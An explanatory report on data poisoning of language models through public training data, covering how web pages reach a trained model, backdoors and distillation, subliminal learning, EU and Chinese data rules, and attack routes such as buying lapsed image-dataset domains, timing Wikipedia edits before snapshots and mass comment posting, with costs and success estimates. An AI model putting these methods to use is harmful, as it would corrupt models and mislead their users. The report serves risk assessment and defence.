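# Public training data as an attack surface: data poisoning, and restrictions on training with public data

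## How public data reaches a deployed model and what data poisoning is

A large language model, the kind of system behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing and code. Much of that collection is public data, such as web pages, code repositories, encyclopedias and other material that anyone can access and often add to. (Policy documents sometimes call it "open-source data", a phrase that can also mean openly licensed or openly shared datasets.) Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. An attacker can do this without breaking into the developer's computers. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, explains that manipulating the material the model learns from is enough.

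Data poisoning predates chatbots. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that learned to recognise computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters. Those systems learned from narrow streams of data, whereas a language model learns from a large part of the public internet.

### Why developers train on public data

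Developers measure training text in tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word. The language model Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which 13.7 trillion were distinct and the rest were repeats, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Web pages supplied 40% of the total and code another 35%. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need more than 70,000 years to read the distinct tokens once. Other models have trained on similar or larger amounts. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports 20.7 trillion tokens for its model, and Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3. Alibaba has not published a total for the later Qwen3.8, as *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen* (2026) notes.

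NIST explains that developers came to scrape so widely because models improve as their training sets grow. It cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) may need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of open models, describes mathematical and instruction-style data as immediately useful, but scarce and quick to stop helping. Its developers expect broad web text to become useful as models get larger, though it made up only 23% to 37% of the three mixtures they considered. A falling share of web text doesn't necessarily mean less exposure, because the totals have grown. Beam's training data is 40% web text, or about 9.5 trillion tokens, which is twice what the older model Olmo 3 took from the web at a share of 76%.

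### The route from web page to assistant

Olmo 3 is a good model for tracing how public data reaches deployment, because its maker, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, released the data and code for every stage. The figures below come from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) unless another source is named. The web page used as an example is an invented gardening blog post about cleaning rainwater tanks. Anyone can comment on the post, and one visitor has left a comment praising a particular brand of filter.

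The blog's owner controls publication, including whether strangers may comment, whether they must log in, and whether anyone reads the comments before they appear. On many small sites, comments appear without anyone reading them first.

Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes copies of many web pages, then uses an automated crawler to fetch the post and store it. It chooses which pages to visit and when, although the blog's owner can ask crawlers to stay away. Nobody checks whether the contents are true. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and with cyber agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, warns that crawled datasets have no trusted curators who might notice a malicious edit. If the owner deletes the comment a week later, the stored copy stays in the archive.

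The model's developer handles the remaining steps, starting with a program that strips out menus, formatting and other clutter and keeps the text. The comment and the article end up in the same file, so later filters judge them together. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a gap in current practice, since the usual tools score whole documents and do not separate what the site's owner wrote from what a visitor added.

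Filtering removes most of the crawl. Olmo 3's developers started with 252.6 billion documents and discarded those that came from blocklisted spam and adult sites, were too short or too long, were full of symbols or repetition, or were not in English. That left 38.8 billion. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* describes a more thorough pipeline that also blocks known malicious domains, runs a classifier for sensitive content and uses language models to grade quality. These checks are all automatic and mostly measure how a text reads, so they are unlikely to catch a false claim in a polite, well-spelled comment.

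Some bad pages pass the filters used to clean training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tracked the output of Nepenthes, a tool that site owners use to trap AI crawlers in a maze of generated junk. The study searched two of the crawls behind FineWeb, a public training corpus built from Common Crawl, and found 36 maze pages. One of them was also among more than 443 million FineWeb documents, with a timestamp that matched, to the second, the crawler's visit. This is about the number the study expected, since its reconstruction of FineWeb's filters let through 3% of such pages. The filters stopped nearly all of this junk, but it wasn't designed to pass them.

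The next step is deduplication. Deleting exact copies cut Olmo 3's pool from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies, while keeping the most recently crawled version of each, cut it to 9.8 billion. A last pass removed long passages that recurred across documents. Deduplication is meant to make training more efficient, but it also weakens the crudest attack, in which someone posts the same page thousands of times.

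The developer then decides how much weight to give each remaining page. For Olmo 3, classifiers sorted web documents into 24 topics and 20 quality grades, and the team drew more heavily on the higher grades. In one illustrative example, the bottom 40% of a topic is left out and the top 5% is included seven times. The final training mix held 3.15 billion web documents, about one for every 80 in the original crawl.

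Graf and colleagues call the chance that planted content ends up in a training corpus its inclusion probability. For a comment, they estimated it by multiplying the chances that a page accepts comments, that text extraction keeps the comment, and that the filters keep the page. The result was 0.13% for a page drawn at random from Common Crawl. The gardening blog does accept comments, so only the last two chances apply, and their product is about 4%. The estimate rests on simulated comments and a single developer's filters, so the odds could be quite different for another pipeline.

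Many developers carry out few of these steps themselves. *OPEN-1B* (2026) combined four public datasets and relied on their publishers' filtering. *Motif 3* (2026) drew about 70% of its 12.5-trillion-token corpus from collections released by the chip maker NVIDIA. A buyer who asks such a developer who examined the data may also have to ask a third party.

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage, and it is where the page affects the model. The developer's machines process the corpus and adjust the model's parameters to make each next token more predictable. For the larger Olmo 3 model, pretraining and the two shorter stages that followed took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors. One of those shorter stages, midtraining, used 100 billion tokens of selected data, 22% of which was high-quality Common Crawl pages, so a page rated highly can be used in training twice. The trained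 model contains no record of a document that anyone could look up and delete, so removing a bad document's influence may require training again from the beginning.

In post-training, the developer teaches the model to follow instructions, refuse certain requests and use tools. The datasets are far smaller, and people can examine them more carefully. Hershkovitz argues that they are also easier to influence because each example carries more weight. NIST adds that developers may gather this data from large numbers of human contributors. The gardening page probably plays no direct part in this stage, but what the model learned from it may survive.

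Finally, the developer tests the model and releases it, often to another company that builds an assistant with it. That company usually doesn't see the training data, and a person who asks the assistant which filter to buy for a rainwater tank sees only the answer.

### The basic terms

The examples in this table are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Deliberately placing or altering training data in order to change how the trained model behaves | A filter maker posts hundreds of fake reviews so that future assistants will recommend its product. |
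| Poison document | One item of training data that an attacker planted | One of those reviews reaches a developer's corpus. |
| Backdoor | Behaviour that a poisoned model shows only when a particular trigger is present | A coding assistant writes sound code for everyone except one company, whose programs get a security flaw. |
| Trigger | The word, string or circumstance that activates a backdoor | The company's name appears in the request. |
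| Attack success rate | The share of test cases in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted | The assistant inserts the flaw in 60 of 100 test requests that name the company, a rate of 60%. |
| Poisoning rate | Poisoned data as a share of all training data | Six million poisoned tokens in a corpus of six trillion make a rate of 0.0001%. |

Two of these measures can mislead. One is the attack success rate, which means little without the same test on a clean model. In one experiment by Graf and colleagues, the unpoisoned model already preferred the attacker's chosen brand in 52.5% of comparisons, and the poisoned model preferred it in 71.5%.

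A poisoning rate can make an attack look much harder or much easier than a document count would. The lowest rate in those experiments was 0.001% of tokens, or about 59 million tokens in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. But Graf and colleagues cite earlier work in which 250 poison documents were enough to install a backdoor. That would be less than one ten-millionth of Olmo 3's 3.87 billion documents.

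### Errors, prompt injection and retrieval

Public data contains many mistakes that nobody planted. NSA treats unintentional errors and duplicates separately from malicious changes, and also sets apart data drift, in which the world comes to differ from the data a model was trained on. Poisoning requires intent. If the visitor to the gardening blog sincerely believed in the filter, the comment was an error or just an opinion; if the manufacturer wrote it to influence future models, it was poisoning, even though the words and their effect on the model could be identical. Propaganda aimed at human readers falls between the two when a crawler collects it. The distinction still matters for defence, because an attacker may adapt when a developer changes how it filters data, and someone making an honest mistake will not.

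NSA's rule of thumb for telling drift from attack in a running system is that gradual change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attacker. This may work for crude sabotage, but it is a poor guide to backdoors, because a model with a backdoor performs normally until the trigger appears, so there may be no change to observe.

Prompt injection happens after training. An attacker places instructions in text that the model will read while it works, such as an email or web page that a user has asked it to summarise, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. NIST attributes this weakness to the design of language models, which receive data and instructions through the same channel. The attack does not change the model's parameters, so removing the hostile text keeps it from affecting the next session, whereas the effects of poisoning remain in the model.

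The third source of confusion is retrieval, in which an assistant looks up documents when someone asks a question. If the assistant searches the web, finds the gardening blog and repeats the comment, the user gets the same bad advice as from a poisoned model. This can happen even though no model has trained on the comment, possibly within hours of its appearance. NIST separates the two by whether the attacker controls training data or material that the system reads at run time, and it classes the poisoning of a retrieval database as a form of indirect prompt injection. Hershkovitz uses "data poisoning" more loosely and at one point includes the manipulation of "upstream knowledge repositories". A claim that an AI system was "poisoned" may therefore refer to either training or retrieval, and a rule that covers only training data would not address retrieval. One rough check is to switch off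 the assistant's search function and ask again. If the assistant still gives the bad advice, the model probably learned it in training, although the check cannot show whether anyone planted it.

### What attackers want and what they can know

An attacker's crudest aim is to degrade the model, making it unreliable in general or causing it to produce nonsense on certain subjects. Hershkovitz considers these attacks comparatively easy to carry out. They are also the kind that ordinary testing is most likely to reveal, at least when the damage is broad.

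An attacker may instead want to spread a belief. Graf and colleagues liken this to propaganda spread through the model. The attacker wants the model to repeat a claim, narrative or recommendation to users who never saw the original text. The attack needs no trigger, and a mild preference for one brand or one version of events is hard to distinguish from the opinions a model picks up anyway.

A backdoor gives the attacker more control but is also harder to use. In its discussion of predictive systems, NIST notes that backdoor attacks require influence both during training and when the model is in use, because someone or something has to supply the trigger. Sometimes the attacker types it. If the trigger is a company's name, the company's own employees will supply it without knowing. NIST lists insecure code and a phrase that switches off a model's safety restrictions among the possible results.

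In the scenario that Graf and colleagues examine, the attacker has the same access as any member of the public and can publish pages, post comments, and run the filtering tools that some developers have released. The attacker cannot see or alter the developer's data, code or model, and does not know which pages a crawler will visit or which of those will survive filtering. Because the attacker cannot choose which pages enter the training data, they have to rely on volume. Developers who publish their sources and filters, as the Olmo team does, give an attacker more information, though how much this helps in practice is an open question. Keeping sources and filters secret also prevents independent researchers from looking for poison in the corpus.

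The delay between data collection and release is a further handicap for the attacker. Olmo 3's web data stopped at the end of 2024, and the model came out almost a year later. Motif 3's data ran to March 2026, and its report appeared in August. Someone who wants to influence what assistants tell people next week would do better to target retrieval. Poisoning pretraining data suits an attacker who can wait and can accept not knowing whether the attempt worked until the model is in use.

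## Deciding whether a system was trained on open-source data

An official worried about poisoning may ask a supplier whether a system was trained on open-source data. "Open-source data" has at least four meanings, so a supplier's honest answer can mislead an official who has a different meaning in mind. The risk of poisoning depends on whether a stranger could have written or altered anything the model learned from, directly or through another model.

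### What "open-source data" can mean

In its broadest sense, open-source data means public data. This includes both the gardening blog with the comment about water filters and the official record of debates in the British parliament. The two carry very different risks because strangers can write on the blog but can't edit the record.

"Open-source data" can also mean data under an open licence. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, call a text openly licensed if the copyright holder lets anyone access, use, modify and share it for any purpose. Licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation don't meet that standard. A licence determines who may copy a text, but it doesn't show whether the text is true or who wrote it. If the blog's owner put an open licence on the site, the page would pass a licence check with the filter comment still on it. The licence may also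 be false, and Kandpal and colleagues warn of "license laundering", in which someone redistributes another person's work under terms they had no right to offer.

Other people use "open-source data" to mean a shared dataset, a packaged collection that anyone can download and, in some cases, edit or add to. An attacker can tamper with the dataset's original sources or with the package itself, and a single bad change may reach every developer who downloads that version. The licence on the package may not cover its contents. Kandpal and colleagues point out that the licence on web corpora such as FineWeb applies to the collection, while the people who wrote the individual pages keep their copyright.

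In intelligence work, "open source" means information that analysts gather from public material, such as news reports and social media. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) describe a defence contractor that advertised software for generating targeting reports from open-source intelligence. They call such intelligence notorious for inaccuracies and misinformation. The risk comes from the data the software retrieves as well as the data used to train it, so a defence buyer and a software supplier could easily misunderstand each other when discussing open-source data.

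None of these meanings has much to do with open model weights. Weights are a model's parameters, and publishing them lets other people run and modify the model. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the think tank CSIS, uses "open" in this sense, describing open models as "those with widely available weights". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, also requires developers of open-source AI to release their code and a detailed description of their training data, but lets them keep some of the data private. An open-source model can therefore be trained partly on data that outsiders can't inspect. Developers can also train a model mostly on the public web and keep its weights secret.

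Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, warns policymakers against treating training data and model weights as one thing, because they need different protection. Encryption and access controls help prevent the theft of weights but do little about poisoned data that a developer has already collected.

### Exposure inherited from another model

Many systems that suppliers describe as trained only on a customer's private files start from a base model, which another developer has already trained on a large general corpus. The supplier's description may be accurate about its own work, which is to fine-tune the base model by adjusting its parameters using a much smaller set of examples. What the model learned from the web may remain unless fine-tuning overwrites it, so the finished system inherits the base model's exposure to poisoning.

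Khlaaf and colleagues raise this problem for military systems, because commercial laboratories have been fine-tuning general models on military data. Safety-critical engineering normally requires a record of everything that went into a product. They argue that nobody can provide such a record for the data and human labour behind commercial models, and suggest that armed forces may need separate models. They note that private data can also be unsafe, because people hired to create or grade it could introduce a backdoor.

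Exposure can also come through synthetic data, which is data generated by another model. In the simplest case, the effect of the poisoning is visible in that data. If poisoned comments have taught an older model to recommend a certain water filter, some of the answers it generates for training a newer model will recommend the filter too, and a reviewer may see nothing wrong with them.

Backdoors transfer less easily from one model to another. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher", but the teacher reveals a backdoor only when the trigger appears. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) tested six existing backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests. It distilled each teacher into a clean student using Alpaca, a popular public set of instructions. When the trigger was present, the teachers gave harmful answers in 10% to 93%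 of tests and the students in fewer than 6%. The triggers rarely occurred in Alpaca, so the students had few examples of the backdoored behavior to learn from.

The same researchers then considered an attacker who plans for distillation and designs the trigger around the data that developers are likely to use. Attack success on student models rose to as much as 60%. The first result is therefore reassuring only about attackers who don't plan for distillation, and developers make such attacks easier to plan when they distil with well-known public datasets.

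A student model can also learn a backdoor from the examples used for distillation, even without a teacher. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) put a trigger in 150 of those examples (5%) and trained some students on the same data with no teacher. When the trigger came at the end of the instruction, Llama and Gemma students still learned the backdoor. Only a small Qwen student needed the teacher to learn it. Someone who finds a backdoor in a distilled model should therefore check the examples before concluding that it came from the teacher.

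### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a teacher model can pass on a preference to a student model through data that never mentions it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher that it loved a particular animal, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators. They then trained a student, which started as a copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining replies without showing it the instruction about the animal. Finally, they asked the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, 100 times each. In one setting, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

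*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises one explanation, which is that training entangles unrelated tokens inside a model, so anything that makes "owl" more likely may also make "087" more likely. A teacher that favours owls then writes certain numbers slightly more often, and a student that learns to copy those numbers also comes to favour owls more. The numbers should have much less effect on a model with a different training history, because its entanglements should be different. This fits the early finding that the effect required teacher and student to share a base model.

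Later studies disagree about how firm that requirement is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. For example, a Qwen student trained on an OLMo teacher's numbers named the cat in 1.2% of answers, down from 2.0% before training. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested far more combinations, mostly with very small models, and found transfer between families. They looked for students that favoured the target animal more than every comparison student did.

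| Teacher and student | Share of runs in which the student beat every comparison student | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia models with the same starting parameters but a different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a test of three animals could easily miss an effect that is usually small and appears in a minority of runs.

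Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. In the wolf experiment, Nief and colleagues saw the figure fall from 50.4% to 12.9% when they removed the instruction that had preceded every training example. The effect disappeared when they retrained all the model's parameters instead of using LoRA, a method that uses less compute and trains only a small add-on. Tang and colleagues, however, got transfer while retraining every parameter of a small Pythia model, so LoRA is not strictly necessary.

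Number lists are unusual training data, and ordinary text seems to carry preferences between model families more readily. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used a Gemma teacher model with a hidden preference for a chosen target to write short answers to everyday instructions, then removed every answer in which they could detect the preference. When the target was Ronald Reagan, the attack success rate was 96% for a Qwen student, 74% for a Llama student and only 6% for a newer Gemma student. Students trained on clean answers scored zero. However, the poisoned teacher had written every example in these datasets, and further tests showed that the effect depended on the poisoned share of the data, not the number of poisoned documents. The result therefore applies best to a developer who takes a whole post-training dataset from one untrusted model.

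A teacher model may pass on a hidden bias without writing any training data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) covers a method in which a biased model only selects examples from existing preference data (pairs of answers with one marked as better). The bias still reached student models of a different kind.

In most of these experiments, researchers gave the teacher its preference through an instruction or direct training on the answer. Tang and colleagues came closer to web poisoning in a second set of tests, where the teacher learned its preference from documents that resembled ordinary prose. A filter removed passages that mentioned the animal from the student's writing, and the teacher graded the rest. The preference still passed to the student. No experiment started with a teacher that had picked up a planted belief from the real web, so the risk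 from that source remains an inference. However, the results show that reading synthetic data isn't enough to rule out inherited exposure, especially when teacher and student share a base model.

### How EU and Chinese rules classify the data

The EU's AI Act requires developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, and classifies data without using the phrase "open-source data". It defines "publicly available datasets" as collections "compiled by a third party" that are free to the public and "readily downloadable as a whole or in predefined chunks", such as copies of Common Crawl. Material gathered online "directly by the provider of the model or on their behalf" belongs to a separate category. Synthetic data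 has its own category, which covers "training the model directly on the outputs of another AI model".

China does use the phrase. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, has rules for "open-source training data" but no entry for it in its list of definitions. The rules point to the licensing sense: developers must comply with "the open-source license agreements of the relevant data sources" or obtain authorisation. Self-collected data, by contrast, includes "self-produced data and data self-collected from the internet". (The standard also limits which sources developers may use.)

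The table compares the two systems. "Probably" marks a reading that neither text confirms.

| Training material | EU template | Chinese standard |
|---|---|---|
| A Common Crawl archive that the developer downloaded | Publicly available dataset | Probably open-source |
| Pages that the developer's own crawler fetched | Crawled and scraped data | Self-collected |
| Pages that the developer fetched from links in a shared dataset | Probably crawled and scraped data | Self-collected |
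| Conversations with the developer's users | User data | User input |
| Text that the developer had another model write | Synthetic data | No category of its own |

Both systems sort material mainly by how the developer obtained it, not by who could have written it, so the gardening page could fall under two different headings depending on whose crawler fetched it. China's rule on links is useful for security because the page behind a link can change after someone publishes the dataset. But China's suggested source checks are lighter for open-source data than for self-collected data. Assessors sample open-source datasets to check their licences, but they sample individual self-collected items to check for a record of when and where the developer got them. A developer who downloads a poisoned dataset with a valid licence could pass the licence check, though the standard separately requires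 content filtering and regular inspection of models for backdoors.

A companion standard deals more directly with the problem. The draft of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024) lists data poisoning as a risk. It would require developers to record the web address of each page they collect and, for AI-generated fine-tuning data, the version of the model that produced it. China issued the final version in April 2025, but the translators of the draft had not found a public copy of its full text by November 2025.

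The EU summary is meant mainly to help people exercise their rights, such as copyright holders who want to know whether a developer used their work. It can also help with inherited exposure, because a developer who modifies an existing model must name that model and link to its summary if one exists. The new summary covers only the data used for the modification, so readers need the original model's summary to learn about the rest. For now, that summary may not exist, because developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish one.

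The summary also omits much that matters for poisoning. Developers must list only the most important web domains they crawled, which for a large company means the top 10% by amount of content, so a small blog would probably not appear. Synthetic text in a public dataset goes under the heading for public datasets, and the model that wrote it may not be named. The synthetic data heading also excludes models that only clean or enrich data, so a model that only selected examples would probably go unmentioned, even though selection alone passed on a bias in the preference-data experiment.

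### Questions that settle the matter

A buyer can get further with five questions than with the phrase "open-source data".

1. Did the developer start from an existing model? If so, ask the other questions about that model too, and about any model it came from.
2. At any stage of training, did material come from a place where outsiders could write, edit or upload?
3. Did the developer collect that material itself, download a packaged dataset or follow a list of links, and who could have changed it along the way?
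4. Did another model write, select or score any of the training data? If so, ask the same questions about that model.
5. Does the finished system read public material while it works?

If the answer to question 2 is yes for any model in the chain, the system has some exposure to poisoning through public data, though this doesn't show that anyone poisoned it. If the supplier doesn't know what the base model was trained on, it's safest to assume that public web data was included. Question 3 helps locate the weak points. Question 5 concerns retrieval and prompt injection, which need different defences.

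The answer to question 2 is almost certainly yes for a frontier chatbot (one built on the most capable models available), because such models need so much text. This is true even if the weights are secret. If the chatbot can also search the web, question 5 needs a separate answer.

A military image classifier is easier to misjudge. Suppose an air force wants software to recognise vehicles in its classified drone footage. The contractor starts with a public backbone, a network that a university has already trained on web photographs, and fine-tunes it on the footage. The contractor can truthfully say that it used only classified images, but question 1 leads to the university's photographs. The classifier has inherited exposure, and if the university distributed its photographs as a list of links, other users of the list may have trained on images that its compilers never saw. Training a new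 network on the footage alone would remove this source of exposure, if the air force had enough footage.

Kandpal and colleagues trained the Comma models from scratch using only the Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed and public-domain text from 30 sources. They found that the models performed about as well as models trained on unlicensed text with similar computing budgets. No earlier model was involved, so question 1 goes no further, but the answer to question 2 is still yes. An outsider would struggle to alter the old books and court decisions in the collection, but it also includes wikis, questions and answers from Stack Exchange, comments on GitHub and pages from 52 Common Crawl archives.

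Some of the licence checks probably also made poisoning harder, though they would not have caught a false statement on a wiki. The team manually reviewed the 1,000 largest web domains with open-licence markers and kept only those whose content was all openly licensed, so an attacker's small new site would have had little chance of getting in that way. The team also avoided AI-generated text because its legal status was unclear, which limits exposure to poisoning passed on through other models' output.

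Suppose a company trains a customer-service model only on conversations written by a frontier chatbot. If it started from a base model, the answer to question 1 is probably already yes. If it trained the model from scratch, the training data contained no web pages, and the supplier could honestly answer no to question 2. Answering question 4 would still trace the data back to the chatbot and the web. This exposure is indirect and probably weaker, since ordinary backdoors mostly failed to survive distillation and hidden preferences passed most reliably between copies of the same model. But the chatbot could also pass on a false claim simply by repeating it in those conversations.

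## Finding where hostile content can enter a public dataset

Researchers have tested several ways for an outsider to get material into a public dataset. Each works because someone in the supply chain assumes something that nobody guarantees, such as that a web address will keep leading to the same picture. They did not poison any dataset that other people use. They measured some weak points on the live internet and simulated or estimated the rest, so some of their figures are more certain than others.

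### Links whose content changes

Some datasets, mostly of images, are too large or too legally risky to share as files. Their maintainers instead publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each image, and each developer downloads the images from the original sites. Developers assume these sites still show what they showed when the maintainers made the list.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls the attack on this assumption split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the developer see different content at the same address. A site's owner could carry it out at any time, but the study concentrates on buying domain names whose owners have stopped paying for them, which anyone can do. The buyer then controls the images that every later download receives from that domain, and doesn't need to know when the downloads will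 happen. The captions stay the same because they are part of the list.

The team looked up every domain in ten datasets and checked which expired ones were for sale. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). The table shows what $1,000 would have bought and which datasets come with hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, so a developer can use it to detect a swapped image.

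| Dataset and year | Images listed | Share on lapsed domains | Minimum share that $1,000 could buy | Hashes of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (2010) | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | Yes, since version 1.2 |
| FaceScrub (2014) | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | Yes |
| VGG Face (2015) | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | No |
| CC-3M (2018) | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | Added after the study |
| Conceptual 12M (2021) | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | Added after the study |
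| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | Added after the study |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | Only a looser kind that an attacker can fool |
| Three larger LAION sets (2022) | 1.3 to 2.3 billion each | 0.29% to 0.55% | 0.01% to 0.02% | Added after the study |

Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it was released, anyone could have bought the domains hosting 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

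To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the team bought six lapsed domains from each one, logged the requests and answered them all with an error message. Over six months, it counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Those counts come from real traffic, but the evidence that the swapped images would affect a model comes from a private copy of LAION-400M. The team used each of ten pictures to replace 1,000 images whose captions named an unrelated object. The trained model labelled six of the ten pictures as the wrong object, so an attacker doesn't need to control the captions.

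The team also searched CC-3M and LAION-400M for domains whose owner and images had both changed since the datasets were released. The only real match was a speculator's site that returned an advertisement in place of every image.

Hashes have not completely prevented split-view poisoning. Three image datasets released after the study first appeared had no hashes. A hash also protects only a developer who checks it. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but nearly all the download scripts people used for them ignored the hashes. Split-view poisoning doesn't affect a developer who uses Common Crawl's archive, because the archive contains the pages themselves.

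### Wikipedia edits

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers undo most vandalism quickly. Developers usually train on a snapshot, a copy of the whole encyclopedia that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes on a schedule. Developers rely on volunteers to remove bad edits before Wikimedia makes the copy. But if Wikimedia's software copies an article while a bad edit is online, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently, even if it was online for only ten minutes.

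Frontrunning poisoning means editing a Wikipedia article just before a snapshot captures it, so that volunteers have little time to undo the edit. Carlini and colleagues used earlier snapshots to predict when the software would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. They could do this because the software worked through articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. They then used 18 months of edit records to measure how quickly volunteers undo edits, and estimated that 6.5% of well-timed edits would end up in the English snapshot.

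The 6.5% figure is safer read as the average chance that one edit would succeed, though the study describes it as the share of Wikipedia an attacker could poison. The study acknowledges that an attacker who tried to edit every article would face rate limits and bans, but one who targeted a single article could try again each time a volunteer undid the edit. The figure is an estimate that no live attack has confirmed. The researchers made no edits because they thought it would be unethical to vandalise Wikipedia.

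Of the 35 other language editions of Wikipedia analyzed the same way, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The estimated share of an edition that an attacker could poison ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so it is easier to predict when each article will be copied. Multilingual training sets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do.

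The snapshots have changed since the study. They used to start on the 1st and 20th of each month, but Wikimedia dropped the mid-month run in January 2026 and released a new set of files, which it recommends as more stable (Wikimedia, 2026). Wikimedia's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025) explains that the new files come from a stored table of page content. The 6.5% estimate depends on the timing of the old process, so it does not apply to the new files.

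However, the old system still produces one file of the current articles, and Wikimedia has no plan to remove it. That file is an obvious choice for training a language model. An attacker now has one chance a month to target it instead of two, but the underlying weakness may well remain.

Wikipedia edits that nobody wants to undo do not need to be timed. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) studied 125 edits by a group of animal welfare advocates. The edits were factual and followed Wikipedia's rules, but the advocates used them to make animal welfare more prominent in articles on subjects such as fast-food chains. The researchers trained a small Llama model on 118 passages from the campaign and 118 random passages from elsewhere in Wikipedia. In all five runs, the ten passages that most affected the model's predictions on animal welfare questions came from the campaign.

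This is weak evidence about the size of the effect. Half of the training text came from the campaign, whereas the campaign's text would be a tiny fraction of a real corpus, and other text about animal welfare might have scored just as well against random passages. The study also measured the model's predictions, not what a chatbot tells its users. But the edits stayed in Wikipedia, and moderators who look for false or unsourced statements have little reason to remove true ones that someone chose for their influence.

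### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia supplied only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's corpus. Attackers can use comment sections to reach a much wider range of sites, most of them monitored by far fewer people. A developer who accepts a page because the site looks respectable also accepts whatever visitors have written there.

To estimate the 0.13% probability that a comment is included, Graf and colleagues first looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl. In their own copies of those pages, they replaced real comments with planted ones, then ran the copies through the text extraction and filters that the Olmo developers use. The table applies their percentages to a million crawled pages.

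| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of pages (0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471). Multiplying all the stages (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives the overall rate of 0.13%. In earlier work, 250 poison documents were enough for a backdoor. To get that many into the corpus, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013).

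Most of those attempts would fail immediately because the page has no comment section. An attacker who skipped such pages would need to post only about 6,300 comments. But the 3.4% includes pages where visitors must log in to comment. In a separate count of pages with comments, only 23% let people post without an account. An attacker who used only those would have to search more than 800,000 crawled pages to find enough places to post.

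Graf and colleagues suggest 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting software. They acknowledge that the real number could be higher, because some sites may block bots in ways that a stored copy of the page doesn't show. The attack might be easier in languages with less text online, where the same number of comments would make up a larger share of the data.

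The filters barely distinguished planted comments from real ones. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments, which the researchers did not consider a significant difference. They also had a language model repeatedly revise its planted comments using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve the chance of passing. The likely reason is that the filters score the whole page and the planted text averaged only about 38 words, so whether it passed depended mainly on the rest of the page.

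The team posted comments only on copies of WordPress running on its own machines. WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments, and its default settings allowed anonymous posts, which then appeared in the extracted text. The team therefore measured the share of pages with comments on the real web but simulated the survival rates. Nobody has tested whether thousands of real sites would accept the comments and leave them up until a crawler arrived.

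### Advertisements and rewritten pages

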